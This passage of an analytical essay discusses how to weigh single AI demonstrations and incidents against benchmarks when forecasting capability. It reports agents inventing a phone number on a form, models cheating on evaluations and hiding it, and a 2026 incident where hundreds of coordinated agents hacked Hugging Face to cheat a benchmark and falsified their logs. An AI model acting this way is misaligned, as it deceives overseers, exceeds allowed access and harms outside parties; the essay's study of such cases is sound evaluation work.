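The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), distinguished what a system knows or can work out (competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (performance). A competent system may still fail for a superficial reason, like a student who knows the answer but can't read the examiner's handwriting. Firestone asked for comparisons that account for the different constraints on people and machines before anyone concludes from a strange failure that a machine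 lacks an ability.

Llama 3.3's empty submission in the trade-records experiment was probably a failure of performance in this sense, since the model had retrieved most of the records on a related task. The research agents' failure is harder to classify. They had AI reviewers comment on their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the problems the human authors later found, so some part of the system could evidently recognise a weak study. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing a better study. They may have lacked the ability to design one, or a different scaffold might have made them use it.

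Performance can also exceed competence, as when a model passes a test by reading the answer in a file. Uneven results therefore don't always reflect uneven abilities.

### What makes a feat more diagnostic

An AI's success is much better evidence of general capability when the problem is new and requires many different skills, the AI has had little practice at that kind of task, and it still succeeds when conditions change.

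Novelty matters because a model may remember the answer to a familiar problem. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming-contest problems published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones published later. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models solve far harder problems, but remembered answers can still inflate a score. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee novelty, because a problem with new details may still use a familiar method.

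A task with varied steps is harder for a specialist. If a task has five steps that each need a different skill, and all must go right, a generalist with a 90 per cent chance at every step will succeed 59 per cent of the time. A specialist with a 99 per cent chance at one step and 50 per cent at the others will succeed only 6 per cent of the time. One success therefore favours the generalist by about 9.5 to 1. If the task needed only the specialist's best skill, a success would slightly favour the specialist. Repeating one kind of step fifty times doesn't have the same effect, because it tests persistence and reliability at a single skill. Being able to retry failed steps also weakens the evidence, since even a poor model may eventually succeed.

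**Little task-specific training** is the sign that Chollet's argument points to, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because developers rarely publish what they trained a model on. Outsiders can at least ask whether a program could score the task, since developers can easily create huge amounts of practice for such tasks. Success at a task that nobody knows how to score automatically is less likely to result from heavy practice.

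Testers can change a task's conditions themselves and check whether the model still succeeds. Roig also cites experiments in which researchers added one irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems, and scores fell by up to 65 per cent. Those results, too, come from older models. His own benchmark, which he built for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, has 19 question templates and fills each one 30 times with random values and files, so that a model can't pass by remembering an answer. He found that rankings on standard benchmarks were a poor guide to rankings on these office tasks, and that newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat the versions they replaced. Changing the numbers in a question helps detect memorised answers, but testers need a different kind of problem to see whether the model's method transfers.

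By these criteria, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a better predictor of success at other tasks than the o1-preview episode, because it required more varied steps and succeeded in more than one company's systems. It is fairly strong evidence that similar agents could break into other companies' networks, but weak evidence that they could choose a good research question, because no part of the attack depended on that kind of judgement.

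## Plan single demonstrations so that they carry evidence

After an unplanned incident, observers have to work out what the system was trying to do, what help it had and how many attempts preceded the result. Someone who plans a demonstration can settle all of this in advance. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that evaluators should regularly run planned demonstrations. In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts a long, realistic task once or a few times, and people judge the attempt mainly by closely reading what the agent did.

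### Benchmarks can err in either direction

Kapoor and colleagues want these demonstrations to supplement benchmarks, which can make a system look better or worse than it is. Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train a model on any task that is precise enough for a program to score. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also used to train models. Even if developers keep the test questions out of the training data, training on very similar ones may raise a model's score more than it improves the model's real work. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study which found that software maintainers would have rejected many of the AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

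Benchmarks can understate ability when an agent fails for a reason unrelated to the skill under test, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) or a button that its tools can't click. Small budgets have the same effect. Running 100 tasks once each would cost $100,000 at $1,000 per task and $2 million at $20,000, so benchmark designers have to choose cheaper tasks or set tighter limits.

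An evaluator can't simply adjust a score for these errors, because their sizes differ between benchmarks and are usually unknown. But a single run can show that a task is possible for an agent, even if the researchers gave it a large budget and helped it past a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues see such a success as an early warning, because what an agent can do today only in favourable conditions may soon become common. Companies and governments need time to prepare, though they can't work out from one run how much time they have.

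Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions. Here are two of their examples, which the rest of this section discusses.

| Dimension | Typical of an open-world evaluation | iPhone app | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Real users, services or platforms | Apple's App Store | Closed environment with no internet |
| Complexity and duration | Days or weeks of human effort, in many linked steps | Ten days, mostly waiting | Two weeks |
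| Number of tasks | One or a few | One | One |
| Human intervention | Allowed for incidental obstacles | Five interventions | Repeated changes to tests and tools |
| Method of evaluation | Close reading of logs | Close reading of logs | Test suites, real programs and the researcher's account |

No single dimension decides whether something is an open-world evaluation, so the compiler counts as one despite its closed environment. An incident may resemble an open-world evaluation on most of these dimensions, but nobody chose a question to test beforehand.

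### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The researchers were more interested in the bureaucracy than in the programming. The bureaucracy included security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had extensive control of a virtual Mac, and people had set up email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts for it.

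An AI agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. Saying only that the agent published an app almost unaided for $1,000 would leave out details that change what the result shows.

**The total cost overstates how expensive the feat is.** Building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of the scaffold's usual 30, and a spammer who wanted to publish hundreds of apps would be unlikely to pay for such frequent checks. During the wait, the agent cut its own running cost from $35 to $3 an hour, without prompting, by passing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes. Setting up the machine and accounts took another eight hours of human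 work and $50, but Kapoor and colleagues expect a spammer to do this setup only once.

People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to a scaffold crash and to steps that needed a person's approval. The other came when the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier. After a prompt from a team member, it found a stored key and carried on. Kapoor and colleagues call this a memory problem rather than a capability gap, which seems too generous. They wanted to know whether an agent could see a process through over several days, and keeping track of its login details is part of that. They admit that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call. The crash doesn't count against Opus 4.6, but anyone using the same model and scaffold might run into it too.

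The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form. It entered a number reserved for fictional use instead of asking the researchers, who discovered this only when they reviewed the logs. The essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues), counts two errors, one of which required intervention. That is accurate, but if the agent had asked for a phone number instead of making one up, people would have stepped in six times. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the number. A count of interventions can therefore make a less honest agent look more independent.

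The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors. These defects would undermine a claim that the agent makes good apps, but the experiment tested whether it could get one published. Apple approved the app despite them, which strengthens the warning about spam. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before making them public. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so nobody knows how the agent would have handled a rejection.

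A more accurate headline would be that people set up an agent's accounts, and the agent then got a simple, slightly faulty app through Apple's review for $25 plus the cost of waiting, with one memory lapse and one false answer on a form.

### One compiler, several claims

People can also disagree about a demonstration because they have different claims in mind. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, who works at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents based on Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system and passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

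This was impressive compared with earlier agents. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project.

By production standards, the compiler was weak. With all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC, a widely used free compiler, did with its optimisations off. It needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and Carlini's demonstration video used GCC's assembler and linker, two other tools needed to produce a working program. The first entry on the project's public list of faults is titled "Hello world does not compile". New features often broke old ones.

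Kapoor and colleagues think reactions were so divided because it was unclear what the experiment was measuring. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work compressed into days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. This explanation is a little unfair to Carlini, who wrote that he wanted to find out what models could "just barely achieve" and listed most of the faults himself. But he had asked for an optimising compiler without saying how efficient its output should be, so readers could apply their own standards. Not all experts were hostile. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, known for his work on the Clang compiler, was generally impressed.

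The experiment supports some claims much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence from the compiler |
|---|---|
| Agents can make progress on a well-specified program for two weeks | Strong |
| Opus 4.6 is better at this than Opus 4.5 | Fairly strong, but Carlini does not say whether both had the same scaffold and budget |
| Agents can write a compiler fit to replace GCC | Against |
| Agents can write equally complex software with no existing version to check against | Very little |

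The last claim fails because Carlini supplied the tests, environment and feedback, which took most of his effort. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then built a tool that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could look for a different bug. A new kind of program would have no existing equivalent to compare with. Kapoor and colleagues' survey lists the human role in this project as "monitoring", but Carlini did much more than that.

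### What a single run leaves open

Kapoor and colleagues concede that a single success is weak evidence of reliability. Single runs are also a poor way to rank models. If two agents have true success rates of 60 and 40 per cent and get one independent run each, the better agent will score higher 36 per cent of the time, the weaker one will score higher 16 per cent of the time, and they will tie the remaining 48 per cent. Comparing models therefore requires more runs or a benchmark.

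Other researchers will struggle to reproduce a run exactly, partly because conditions change. Apple may revise its forms, and a future agent may find the published account of the experiment online. Repeating the task a year later would then test a different mix of skill and available information.

Human help can get an agent past an irrelevant obstacle, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did itself. Judging this takes experts and a lot of time. The record of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed something important in the records they read.

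### Six recommendations for reporting

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers state which capability they are measuring and what they would conclude from a success. This prevents people from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For example, Carlini could have written beforehand that success meant compiling Linux, however inefficient the resulting code. The argument about GCC would then have been about a separate question.

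They also recommend recording when, why and how people intervene. Without such a record, readers may credit the agent with a person's work or blame it for an obstacle that no agent could have overcome. Reporting only that there were five interventions would have made the app agent look much more dependent on people than it was.

Analysing and publishing the logs guards against assuming that a good result came from the intended ability. Publication also lets outsiders check whether the researchers saw only what they expected. The logs can be useful for other work too. For example, *Transect* (2026), which presents software for examining records of long agent runs, used data from a later CRUX experiment as its case study.

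The recommendation to monitor runs as they happen is mainly meant to prevent harm, such as the hundreds of unsolicited emails that agents tried to send in a project called AI Village. But monitoring can also prevent a mistaken inference, because researchers can correct a problem before the rest of the run depends on it. If someone had noticed the invented phone number in time, the researchers could have supplied a real one and removed any doubt about whether the submission relied on a false answer.

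Dry runs help researchers avoid mistaking a broken test for an incapable agent. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) reports that one step failed in all 33 baseline trials that reached it because the host computer lacked a feature the software needed. One practice run would probably have revealed the fault. Researchers should also report their dry runs. If they improve the scaffold until the agent can do the task and then report only the successful run, readers will think the agent succeeded on its first attempt. The two dry runs before the app experiment stopped before submitting anything to Apple, so they didn't give the agent extra chances to pass the review.

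Reporting what a demonstration cost prevents readers from confusing what is possible with what is practical. It also helps them judge a failure, since an agent that was still making progress when its budget ran out might have succeeded with a larger one. The total cost alone is not enough, as the $1,000 app shows.

**Researchers should also commit to publishing the result, whatever it is.** None of the six recommendations requires this, but attempts to test AI-written research papers by submitting them to conferences show why it is needed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. Some of those acceptances could easily be luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them.

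### The newest CRUX experiment

Kirgis and colleagues designed the newest CRUX experiment partly to avoid this problem. In that study, discussed above, agents tried to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues call the study a shadow evaluation because each agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their answer.

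Before running it, they asked 12 collaborators to predict what would happen. The median prediction gave a 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not much of a surprise. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the scaffold. The most surprising result was therefore how well the agents handled the engineering, even though the attempt at research failed. Without the recorded predictions, people could easily have claimed afterwards that they had expected this.

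The two verdicts are weak evidence by themselves. If each paper independently had a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, both would be rejected 49 per cent of the time. If such agents almost never succeed, both would be rejected nearly every time, so two rejections favour that view over the 30 per cent estimate by only about 2 to 1. The logs add much more, because they show both agents dropping promising ideas after inadequate tests. A reader who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell this from bad luck with a reviewer.

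Human help makes an agent's failure more convincing. The researchers gave the agents an extra 24 hours and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly, but the authors rejected the papers despite this help. If the authors had accepted them, the help would have weakened any claim that the agents worked alone.

The scaffold bug has the opposite effect. It forced 14 resets in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two papers were of similar quality. The run with more resets did score lower, 1 out of 6 against 2, but with only two runs that could easily be chance. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol supports their view better, because it used a different scaffold and failed in a similar way. Unlike the Claude agents, that agent ran out of money, spending its whole $3,000 in just over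 two days.

The research agents used Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one that published the app. Anyone who had taken the app as a sign that Claude agents could handle long projects in general would have wrongly expected them to handle this one. Other evaluators have seen similar weaknesses in stronger models. METR (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index.

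Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Those doubts could have influenced which questions the team chose and how it read the logs. The team plans to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models. In their essay about the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say they would also like to include "adversarial collaborators" in the core team. People who expect agents to succeed would have good reason to look for faults in the scaffold before the run, when the team could still fix them.

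## Weigh the event against systematic measurements and revise the forecast

Most incidents have no recorded prediction, so observers have to compare them with earlier measurements. Epoch AI did this on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It argued that the hacking involved was not surprising. The details would have been hard to predict, but expert assessments and several independent benchmarks had already suggested that the strongest models could carry out such an attack with their safeguards off.

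### What earlier tests had shown

Some of Epoch's evidence came from benchmarks in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. On one of them, ExploitBench, Mythos once built an attack more reliable than the best earlier human attempts. Other tests came closer to a complete operation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how models did on two simulated company networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers staged attacks with many steps and FrontierCyber, a newer benchmark in which the model must find flaws in real software and devices without being told where to look.

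| Test | Result | How the July attack differed |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview built attacks from 157 of 898 known flaws | Nobody pointed out the flaws |
| AISI's simulated networks | Mythos Preview took over one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10 | The target had defences, and the agents started outside it |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 11 scenarios at least once | The systems were real |
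| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 19 of 197 tasks | The agents had to get through several systems |

No single test matches the attack, but together the tests cover most of its parts. The largest gap was defended targets. AISI's networks had no defences and gave the model a foothold at the start. AISI warned that its results did not show how models would do against defended systems in the real world. The attack provided some of that evidence, though Hugging Face may be easier to attack than most companies. Willison (2026) quotes Martin Alderson as saying that Hugging Face has more interfaces running untrusted models and code than he can count.

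Epoch AI also built an index of hacking ability from about 15 benchmarks, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). In July, Epoch said that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were both very large leaps over the earlier trend.

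Irregular's results make the second leap look smaller. Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had already found the most serious flaws that Sol found. Sol's average cost per success was about the same or a little higher. Sol also did poorly against well-protected targets and could not reliably carry out many kinds of operation from start to finish. If GPT-5.5 already had much of the relevant skill, the attack was even less of a surprise, which strengthens Epoch's conclusion. But the index, which is part of Epoch's evidence, may then overstate how suddenly the skill appeared.

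Another limitation of the index, which Epoch pointed out in June, is that it mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws. No benchmark that was still hard enough measured how well they find new ones. The best available evidence on finding flaws was indirect. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

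A leap in hacking is also not necessarily a leap in general capability. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its general index have risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### Surprise at the ability and surprise at the choice

Epoch's argument is about what the models could do. The models chose to commit what would be a serious crime for a human, just to cheat on a benchmark, and Epoch called that choice a separate and very important aspect of the incident.

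People had some evidence about that choice too. In June, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published the same week as OpenAI's disclosure, found that every model it tested sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that a forecaster can't use a model's hacking scores to predict its propensity to cheat. AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

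Given these rates, some kind of cheating in OpenAI's test was very likely. The rates didn't show whether a model would attack an outside company in order to cheat, or what a thousand agents would do if they could exchange messages.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators behind the METR and Redwood Research report, wrote afterwards that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, but she found hundreds working together. Some gave up on their own tasks to help the group, and many tried to falsify the record of their actions. These findings changed her mind about how the agents behaved. She reported no similar surprise about their ability, and said she continued to expect extremely rapid progress.

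Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had a similar reaction in issue 471 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. His worry about people losing a conflict with machines "went up a lot" because of the agents' communication and selflessness, which scared him more than anything else in the incident.

Scott Alexander was much less surprised. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that AIs had been finding strange ways to cheat for years and had recently become excellent hackers, so the attack followed from two known facts. When Sam Altman said the attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", Alexander answered that he found it hard to understand people who had revised their views because of it, especially someone who had read as much about AI risk as Altman.

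Alexander also quoted Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Many people Shlegeris knew had concluded from the attack that current alignment techniques don't work, and he thought the argument was invalid. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied any alignment training to some of the models involved. If so, those models would have been equally likely to attack whether or not such training works, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. He didn't claim that the training would have prevented the attack. He feared that people worried about AI would overclaim and look foolish when more evidence came out.

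| | Claim at issue | View of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The models could do this, and were capable hackers more broadly | Earlier tests pointed to it |
| Cotra | Agents are inclined to do such things | Much worse than expected |
| Alexander | Agents are inclined to do such things | Mostly predictable |
| Shlegeris | Alignment training fails to change what models are inclined to do | Possibly no evidence either way |

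None of the four argued that the models could do this reliably. Epoch and Cotra hardly disagree, although the words "no surprise" and "shocking" would look contradictory in headlines about the attack. Shlegeris's warning is also compatible with Cotra's alarm, because agents without alignment training can still be dangerous.

Cotra and Alexander disagree about propensity, but they were reacting to different evidence. Alexander was writing in July, mainly from the first public accounts. Cotra had also expected something fairly ordinary until she read the logs. Alexander did update slightly, since he conceded that it had been "just barely" plausible that AIs would never go rogue and hack people. Someone who had been 95 per cent sure that AIs would do this could move by at most five points when it happened, while someone who had given it 30 per cent would move by 70.

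How much to infer from the agents' cooperation is still disputed. Cotra felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with known cheating six months earlier. Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. The earlier cases involved single agents, so some of the increase comes from a setting in which many agents could find each other. But OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, and they opened the channels themselves. Even if the setting explains why cooperation was possible, it doesn't explain why so many agents took part.

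Shlegeris seems right about what the July attack can show. His guess has limits, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, took part. AISI's own incident is better evidence about alignment training, because Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble there and, as another released model, presumably had Anthropic's usual training.

### A procedure for revising a forecast

1. Write down the forecast you would have made before the event.
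2. Find the systematic measurement closest to what happened.
3. Decide whether the event falls within the range that the measurement implied.
4. If it does, leave the forecast roughly where it was. If it does not, revise the forecast, your trust in the measurement, or both.

People who have just learned the outcome are poor judges of what they used to expect. Epoch had published its index before the attack, which makes its claim more credible, but it had not published a probability that models would break into a company by the end of the summer. It is better to record expectations in advance. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on earlier questions), who predicted how fast AI would progress given various hypothetical test results. When a real result resembles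 one of the hypothetical ones, each forecaster's update is already recorded.

The closest measurement should match the event in the type of task, the model and the conditions, and concern the same claim. A hacking score can't be used to judge whether agents will cooperate. The incident can't serve as its own measurement either. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that finding flaws in the wild is not a benchmark, because the result depends on the choice of system, timing, tools, set-up and luck. FrontierCyber still uses real products but fixes the starting conditions and the objective, so it is the best match for the skill used in July.

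GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at about one FrontierCyber task in ten. If we treat that as its chance of breaking into a comparable product, and it can reach ten such products, it would break into at least one 65 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the products in a benchmark are not a random sample and the chances are not independent. But a success somewhere was clearly within the range the benchmark suggested, and the unreleased model that drove the attack was more capable than Sol. None of the tests on Epoch's list measured the scale of cooperation, so they gave no range for it.

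Forecasters who knew these results should have changed their forecasts of hacking skill only a little. They had no score for cooperation to compare with the event, so they should have become more worried about it and much less certain, and asked for a test of it.

When a measurement does cover the event and seems to contradict it, the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent confident in a test that implies a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt, and thinks the true chance is 30 per cent if the test understates the model's ability. If the model then succeeds on its first attempt, the forecaster's confidence in the test should fall from 80 to 21 per cent. The forecast for the next attempt should rise from 7.6 to 24 per cent, because the forecaster now trusts the test less.

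There was good reason to suspect that hacking tests understated models' ability. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main suite on every attempt, even with a tight token limit, so the suite could only set a lower bound on its ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February, and the next two leading models beat that trend as well. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported the same problem with tests across the field two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

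### Four combinations of scores and successes

| | Striking success | No striking success |
|---|---|---|
| **High scores** | Little change, except on anything the tests left out | Ask whether the system had the opportunity and the inclination |
| **Low scores** | Suspect luck, outside help or a test that understates ability | Little change, if the tests were demanding enough |

The Hugging Face attack belongs in the top left for hacking skill. It mainly showed that high scores on that skill can carry over to attacks on a real company with defences.

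When a model has a high score, the absence of a striking success can be weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview could not be so dangerous, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. But developers restricted who could use these abilities. A model may also rarely use an ability it has. Suppose a model would succeed at half of its attacks but starts one in only 1 of every 100,000 runs. There is a 95 per cent chance that 10,000 runs would include no successful attack. That result would be evidence about how often the model attacks, but almost no evidence about whether it can succeed. Some incidents will also go unnoticed. AISI found that models often failed to admit cheating when asked about it.

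In the o1-preview episode, the model appeared to have a striking success despite a low score. A flaw in the test infrastructure, visible in the log, explained most of the mismatch. If the model had succeeded without that flaw, OpenAI would have had good reason to doubt its scores.

Low scores and no successes justify a low estimate of a model's chance of success, but scores can rise quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber tasks, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the benchmark. Success on the easy tasks rose from 14 to 63 per cent. Neither model solved any task in the hardest group, and Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. A forecaster should still consider successful attacks on such targets unlikely for now, but shouldn't assume that they will remain unlikely for several more releases.

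That comparison is better evidence of an advance in hacking than the July attack was, because both models faced the same tasks. Irregular's predictions of difficulty were of little use for Sol, though, which did slightly better on the "hard" tasks (17 per cent) than on the "easy" ones.

### How forecasters revised in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts and explains why. One of its main milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

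Most of the reasons they gave came from systematic measurements. METR had improved its time-horizon benchmark, new models had continued the fast trend on it, and Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, a reason closer to an impression than a measurement. At a steady four-month doubling time, that cut brings his forecast date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision.

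The AI Futures Project published its next update on 16 August, almost four weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The forecasters moved their dates only slightly earlier, and the attack was not among their reasons. They had added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programming. They had also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

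The uplift method shows why a hacking incident didn't matter much to the forecasters. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. An attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence about any of these three estimates, so it was reasonable to leave it out, although the same people might revise a forecast about loss of control a good deal because of it. The update also predates the findings that alarmed Cotra.

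Larger groups of forecasters also revised their views slowly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of 264 experts and superforecasters that ran from 20 April to 11 May, before the attack. They rated how important AI would be by 2040, as they had about nine months earlier, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Assuming that AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the experts' median date for this was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

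A small revision can be a mistake. The survey also asked for the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, so most of the growth expected by December had happened in under three weeks. The experts' forecast implied that time horizons would double about every seven months. AISI calculates that they had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. That rate would have given a forecast of about six hours, so the experts did not follow the available measurements closely enough.

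Individual forecasters have also tended to revise their forecasts in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracked people who had made several public forecasts of human-level AI. In 2025, only one of them moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier. Many of them follow the same benchmarks, so their agreement is less informative than it looks. They may have given too much weight to the latest year's news, or they may have responded correctly to a real slowdown followed by an acceleration.

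### When a changed belief should change a decision

A forecast can move a long way without changing what anyone ought to do. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when

probability of the loss > *C* / *L*

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking once the probability of the loss exceeds 2 per cent. An incident that raises the probability from 1 to 3 per cent therefore changes the decision, while a much larger rise from 5 to 20 per cent does not, because the precaution was already worth taking at 5. If the precaution would prevent only 40 per cent of such losses, the threshold rises to 5 per cent.

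Discussing laboratory leaks, Alexander argues that someone who would ban dangerous research at 27.5 per cent should probably ban it at 20. This assumes that the threshold for a ban doesn't lie between those numbers, which is plausible for a single policy. But an AI developer usually has several options. Suppose better monitoring means a loss of 1, delaying a release a loss of 10 and stopping a project a loss of 25, and each would prevent a loss of 50. The thresholds are then 2, 20 and 50 per cent, so a rise in the estimated risk from 15 to 30 per cent justifies delaying the release but not stopping the project. Developers who work out their thresholds beforehand will know which incidents should change their plans, and can avoid arguing about updates that make no difference.

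An incident can also change the estimate of *L* or *C*. Alexander criticises people who took comfort from how little harm the July attack did. The first case of a danger may be mild because the danger is still growing, or just by luck, so it is weak evidence of how bad later cases could be.

Some precautions work only if others take them too. Suppose three companies each think there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 50. A precaution costs each company 1, but prevents the disaster only if all three adopt it. A company that gives each rival an independent 30 per cent chance of joining expects to save 0.3 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.45, so it stays out. If a public incident persuades it that each rival is 80 per cent likely to join, the expected saving rises to 3.2 and it should join, even though its estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

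This is why Alexander argued, in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, that **dramatic events matter much more for coordination than for belief.** His example is the scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Hollywood insiders already knew that abuse was common, and may have known that their colleagues knew. The scandal made the abuse common knowledge, so people who wanted to act could expect support instead of retaliation.

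Something similar may have happened with AI in July 2026. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing The Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Alexander thinks progress would slow by less than 10 per cent if only one company stopped, so each company has little reason to stop unless it expects others to do the same. The attack had barely changed his views, but he agreed that the letter raised humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points.

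The timing doesn't prove that the attack led to the letter, and the attack's political effect was uneven. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes accounts of Altman's visit to Congress in which he said Hugging Face had "not really" come up. After METR's findings appeared, Platformer described a new debate about whether the findings should push lawmakers to move faster on pacing.

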